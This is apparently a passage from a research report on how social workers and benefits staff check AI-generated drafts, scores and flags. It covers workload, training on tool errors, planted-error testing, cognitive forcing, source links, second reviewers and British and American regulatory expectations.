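Delay is the best-measured consequence of overload in social services, though the evidence does not involve AI. Magesh and colleagues note that a surge of claims overwhelmed American unemployment offices during the pandemic, and the share of payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. In child protection, Quinn (2026), in *Missouri child welfare workers say restructuring is putting children’s safety at risk*, reports that internal records show thousands of cases falling behind, and that workers describe soaring caseloads and rushed abuse investigations.

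Clients may also get less of a caseworker's attention. The clearest sign is in Swindon, where assessment conversations became much shorter once staff had an AI tool. The new average was 35 minutes according to Community Care and 30 according to the government. But those staff liked the tool, so strain is not the obvious explanation for the shorter conversations.

Burnout could also weaken oversight by causing social workers to resign, even if those who remain check as carefully as before. A social worker who leaves takes away knowledge of the family that is not in the file, and the replacement is less able to notice that a score or a draft is wrong. A tool that relieves staff could have the opposite effect by reducing turnover. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe. But their answers don't show that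 they would actually resign, and no comparable evidence turned up for caseworkers.

The link between strain and missed errors is also unmeasured in social services. The Los Angeles experiment counted missed errors but did not vary how busy or tired the advisers were. Tired workers would presumably catch fewer errors, but they might also reject fewer correct outputs, so an agency that tracked only overall accuracy could miss the harm. The worker in the invented example at the start, checking a tool that was right 90% of the time, had 88.5% accuracy. Suppose exhaustion makes the same worker accept 98% of the correct outputs instead of 95%, and catch only 20% of the errors instead of 30%. Accuracy then rises to 90.2% (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2), but the number of errors reaching clients also rises, from 70 to 80 per 1,000 outputs.

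## Training, time and design: what makes checking more reliable

Agencies decide how much time caseworkers have for checking, how much they are taught about the tool, what appears on the screen, and whether anyone reviews their work. Few experiments have tested these choices on caseworkers. Much of the evidence comes from students and paid online participants, who had no clients waiting and did not answer to a regulator.

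### Time for the check

In an invented example, a social worker makes 10 visits a week, and an AI transcription tool saves her 30 minutes of drafting per visit, or five hours a week. Checking each draft takes her 12 minutes, or two hours a week, so the tool saves her three hours overall.

If a manager assigns new cases based on the claimed five hours of savings, the caseworker ends up two hours short every week. She can work unpaid or cut something. The checks also take two hours, and a skimmed draft looks the same in the file as a carefully checked one, so the checks are the easiest thing to cut.

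The result depends heavily on each check taking 12 minutes, and at 30 minutes the tool would free no time. A council needs to time the checks before deciding how to use the time saved. It can also spend longer on some documents than others. The same two hours would cover six minutes each for five routine notes and 18 minutes each for five that could affect whether a child stays at home.

### Training on what the tool uses and where it fails

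Some caseworkers don't know that they are working with an algorithm. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes staff who knew their agency's assessments well but did not recognise the automated parts, even though those parts routinely frustrated them. In Douglas County, some teams still believed after three hours of training that the risk score included parents' court records.

A list of what the tool uses and what it leaves out would address both problems. A description of its usual mistakes may help even more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to AI errors. In one study, descriptions of where a system tends to fail made people better at finding its errors in three kinds of task. For a transcription tool, the description might list mixing up siblings' names and sometimes turning a figure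 of speech into a symptom. A social worker with 12 minutes would then know which sentences to check most carefully.

Describing the model's errors takes more work than running the training session, because somebody has to collect the errors and then collect them again whenever the vendor changes the model. Out-of-date training can mislead staff. One Allegheny County screener, for example, still allowed for benefit records that the model no longer used.

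### Practice on wrong outputs, with the answers

Caseworkers get little chance to learn from the mistakes of a fairly good tool. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and a caseworker checks 25 a week, she will come across one error every two weeks on average. If she catches 30% of them, she will notice one about every seven weeks and probably never hear about the rest. In a practice session with 10 wrong drafts, she would see as many errors as in 20 weeks of ordinary work.

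The session should also reveal the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, the first on 123 American undergraduates. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one with a good record did no better.

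An assistant that is always wrong is much easier to recognize as unreliable than one that is wrong 2% of the time, so caseworkers would presumably need more than five examples.

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of practice on casework decisions. In a randomised online experiment, novices made a series of practice decisions about reports of child maltreatment with the help of an AI prediction. They came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they drew on the written account of each case, which the AI had not seen.

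This is promising because such practice is cheap and puts no family at risk. However, novices who disagree with the tool as experienced workers do are only as accurate as those workers. The researchers used experienced workers as the benchmark because child protection has no set of correct answers that matches both what the tool predicts and what the worker is trying to decide.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

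Where outputs do have right answers, the practice files can also measure how well staff check. The agency plants known errors in realistic test files, mixes in correct files and counts how many of the errors staff correct. If *c* is the catch rate and *m* the margin of error it will accept, with 95% confidence, the number of planted errors it needs is:

n = 1.96² × c × (1−c) ÷ m²

Nobody knows *c* in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. If staff then corrected 48 of the 96 errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. A margin of five points would require about 384 errors.

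Twelve social workers could each check eight of the 96 errors. With 96 correct files mixed in and 12 minutes for each check, each person would spend a little over three hours. The result would describe only the team, because eight errors leave a margin of error of about 35 percentage points for any one worker. The formula also treats every check as independent, but how careful or hurried a worker is tends to affect whether she catches most of her eight errors or misses most of them, so a prudent agency would plant somewhat more than 96.

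A test of how well caseworkers catch errors should include correct files as well as files with planted errors, because otherwise a worker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It should not use live cases, where a planted error that someone missed could end up in a child's record. People who know they are being tested are probably more careful than usual, so the catch rate in everyday work may well be lower than in the test.

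### Deciding before the tool answers

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for instance by making them wait for it or commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such designs on 199 American adults recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient that contributed most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. The AI was wrong about the ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

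| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong. People would still have done much better on those questions without AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing also made people reject correct suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes the same drawback. The table implies that when the suggestion was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time with an explanation and about 67% with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when suggestions were wrong and lowered it by five when they were correct. At those rates, it would lower overall accuracy for any tool that is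 right more than about 79% of the time (0.19 ÷ 0.24). These are rough figures from a task about food, but they suggest reserving forcing for documents where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

Forcing does not always help people catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task resembles child protection screening much more than choosing ingredients does. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and gives the example of doctors who tire of alerts.

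Another reason to hold back the tool's answer is that people who see one seem to forget that sometimes the right response to a case is that nobody can tell yet. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, which the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline any question. In the first of five experiments, those without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share fell from 35% to 1%.

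Films are very different from casework, and the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. But some software shows caseworkers its answer without being asked, as the Disclosure and Barring Service's summary tool does.

A social worker back from a home visit could spend two minutes listing the most important things she saw and heard before she opens the draft. Comparing the draft with her list would make omissions easier to spot. At 10 visits a week, this would take her 20 minutes. The idea is untested, and it might make her less likely to change her mind, since the Douglas County teams reached their own view first and then almost never changed it.

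### Explanations, sources and warnings

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and links to sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. In the study, 308 members of the American public each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An answer from a fictional AI called Theta appeared beside each question. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants were not told which. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

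| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 74% |

*The last column applies the formula for final accuracy to the two columns before it.*

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources alone, but they still accepted two-thirds of them. For a tool that is usually right, showing both explanations and sources would produce the largest number of correct decisions. But an agency that mainly wants to keep false statements out of its files might prefer sources alone, even though staff would reject more correct answers.

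Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When people did click, they spent about a minute longer on the question. When Theta was wrong, they got 37% of questions right if they clicked on a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't click. Part of that gap may be because careful people click more. The links in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every AI tool. Caseworkers who have to answer for a decision may open sources more often than paid volunteers do, but the Los Angeles chatbot experiment can't show whether they do, because its suggestions cited no sources.

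The effort of checking probably matters a great deal. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than doing the task from scratch. A link to the right paragraph of a state's SNAP manual is more likely to meet that condition than a link to the whole manual.

Some of Theta's wrong answers came with an explanation that contradicted them. The one about Brazil gave population figures that worked out at about half. People rejected 30% of these answers, compared with 17% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for and highlight such contradictions.

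General warnings are easier to add than any of these measures, but they do less. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A worker can't tell from a permanent warning which sentence to doubt. Marking the most uncertain words in a model's output is more specific and has changed people's behaviour in some studies, though Blanchard and colleagues think it is harder for organisations to put into practice.

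Staff preferences are a poor guide to which design to buy. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed four versions of a chatbot with identical health content to 61 community health workers in rural India, who were frontline staff but not social workers. The workers most liked the version that used stories about their peers, and often trusted it even when it was wrong. They least liked the version written in the health department's formal voice, which prompted them to pause and cross-check.

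### Second reviewers, and staff who disagree

A second reviewer can catch some of the errors the first one misses. If each catches 40% of errors and they work independently, they will catch 64% between them (1 − 0.6²). But if each also rejects 5% of correct outputs, they will wrongly reject almost 10% of correct outputs between them, and the checking time doubles. The reviewers are also unlikely to be independent. A supervisor who sees that a trusted colleague has approved a note, or who reads the same incomplete summary, will tend to miss the same errors.

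Team discussion can fill gaps in one person's knowledge of the tool, as it did in Douglas County, but the teams there also tended not to question scores that supported their decisions.

Finding an error achieves little if the worker would rather not report it. Polish clerks and Allegheny screeners often found it easier to accept the computer's result. The case for protecting staff who override the computer rests mainly on such evidence from interviews and observed behaviour.

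Marcoccia and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that penalties for wrong answers can make people more careful. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When AI advice appeared automatically, these stakes raised the share of questions people declined from 1% to 7%, and the share they got right from 7% to 14%. An agency that requires a written reason for every override but never for an acceptance creates nearly the opposite incentive, because rejecting the AI's advice takes more work than accepting it.

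It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both. Some of the extra overrides would be mistaken, and the sample would show how many.

### Sending reviewers to the likeliest errors

No agency can recheck every case, so it matters which ones it chooses. American states have a new reason to choose carefully, because from October 2027 any state with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of its benefits. Some states already have an experienced worker recheck selected cases before benefits go out.

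*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal records of past errors to simulate three ways of choosing what to recheck. No staff took part, and the AI tool in the simulation does not exist yet.

In the first approach, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search selected parts of the riskiest cases, such as earned income. Chohlas-Wood assumes that each part takes 10 minutes to review and that the reviewer has a 50% chance of fixing any error in it. In the second approach, a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay slip. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags are genuine, and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and fixes 80% of the real errors. In the combined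 approach, reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, then search the cases without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at 6% or above, the risk model alone brought 25 below the threshold, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two combined brought 26. Where both the risk model alone and the combination could get below the threshold, the risk model typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

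Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, of which about 9.6 are genuine, and fix 7.7 errors. Without flags, the reviewer can do six searches in an hour. If one search in five (an invented figure) concerns a part of the case that contains an error, the reviewer fixes 0.6 errors. Chohlas-Wood varied most of the assumptions, including the review times and the tool's ability to detect errors, but not the share of false flags. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions. Even if only 20% of flags were genuine, the reviewer would fix about 1.9 errors an hour, three times as many as without flags.

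The more serious limitation is that the tool can't flag an error unless something in the file contradicts the application. If an applicant never mentions a second job, there may be no such contradiction. In Massachusetts, the simulated reviewers dealt with every flag and the state's error rate was still above 6%. The combined approach has a similar limitation, because reviewers don't search a flagged case any further. A reviewer who confirms a small mistake in the rent would move on without looking at the income.

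False flags could also delay benefits or lead to needless requests for documents. The simulation leaves out these effects and the cost of building the tool. A state could start with a simpler method. Chohlas-Wood cites one state that expected to cut its error rate by about a quarter using three simple rules to select cases. Its experienced staff took less than five minutes to check a case's income.

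### What professional bodies and regulators expect

*Generative AI and Social Work* (2025), from the professional association BASW, is the clearest British statement on training and workload. It says that employers should not expect social workers to use a generative AI tool without training and clear guidance on it, and should name a senior practice lead for the ethical use of AI. If the tools save time, social workers should spend it on work with people, and employers should not use it to justify bigger caseloads or fewer posts. The manager in the example above would go against that advice even by adding only enough cases to fill the three hours that the tool really frees. BASW also wants more important tasks to be checked more carefully, so that recommendations get closer scrutiny than the minutes of a routine meeting.

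BASW can't enforce any of this against an employer. The regulator, Social Work England, can enforce its professional standards, but only against individual social workers. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* tells staff that those standards apply even though there is no statutory guidance on AI in the field. The national guidance of November 2026 is also non-statutory. Social workers therefore have a binding duty to keep accurate records, but most of what is expected of their employers is only advisory.

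Training has not caught up with the duty to check AI output. According to slides by Blackmore (2026), a director at the regulator, 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice. The practice educators who teach students on placement may not be able to fill this gap. *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that none of those questioned knew of an AI policy at their workplace. A few were trying out tools by themselves, often covertly.

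Regulators are still debating how detailed their guidance on AI should be. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) reports on a round table in May with other regulators, senior social workers and people with lived experience. Some participants worried that detailed rules would soon be out of date and might undercut the principle that social workers are accountable for how they use AI. Others wanted guidance that would help prevent mistakes that could lead to disciplinary cases. The group also discussed making AI part of social workers' continuing training, partly because heavy reliance on the tools could erode their skills.

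A principle such as "check for accuracy" will outlast a rule about a particular product, but it gives little help to a social worker whose manager allows two minutes for a check that takes 12. A rule that employers must measure checking time and include it in workloads would not date quickly either.

### When training cannot help

There is an obvious objection to putting much faith in training. A worker can't catch an error that nothing in front of her reveals, or one in a document she has no time to read. If these limits are independent of each other, the catch rate is roughly a product:

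c = i × t × s

Here *i* is the share of errors that a worker could detect from the available information, *t* is the share of outputs she has time to check properly, and *s* is the share of detectable errors she notices when she checks.

A worker for whom *i* is 0.6 and both *t* and *s* are 0.5 catches 15% of errors. Excellent training that raised *s* to 0.8 would bring her to 24%, while giving her time to check everything, with no training, would bring her to 30%. Perfect skill without more time would also bring her to 30%. Even with perfect skill and time to check everything, she would catch only 60% unless she had more information.

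Information may be the hardest of these to supply. National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), a bibliography, summarises a study by Wilkins and Benett that gave the same 12 anonymised referrals to 581 social workers and to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's predictions were more accurate than the average social worker's on 11 of the 12, though the difference was not statistically significant. A social worker who has only the documents the AI has read may therefore have little to add. Her advantage comes from having met the family or being able to phone them. In Michigan, staff discovered that some fraud findings were wrong only when they contacted the claimant.

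Training can still teach people to recognise when they cannot check something themselves. A supervisor who was not at a home visit cannot confirm a note of what the mother said, however well she knows the software. She can send the note back to the colleague who was there, if the agency accepts that as part of her job.
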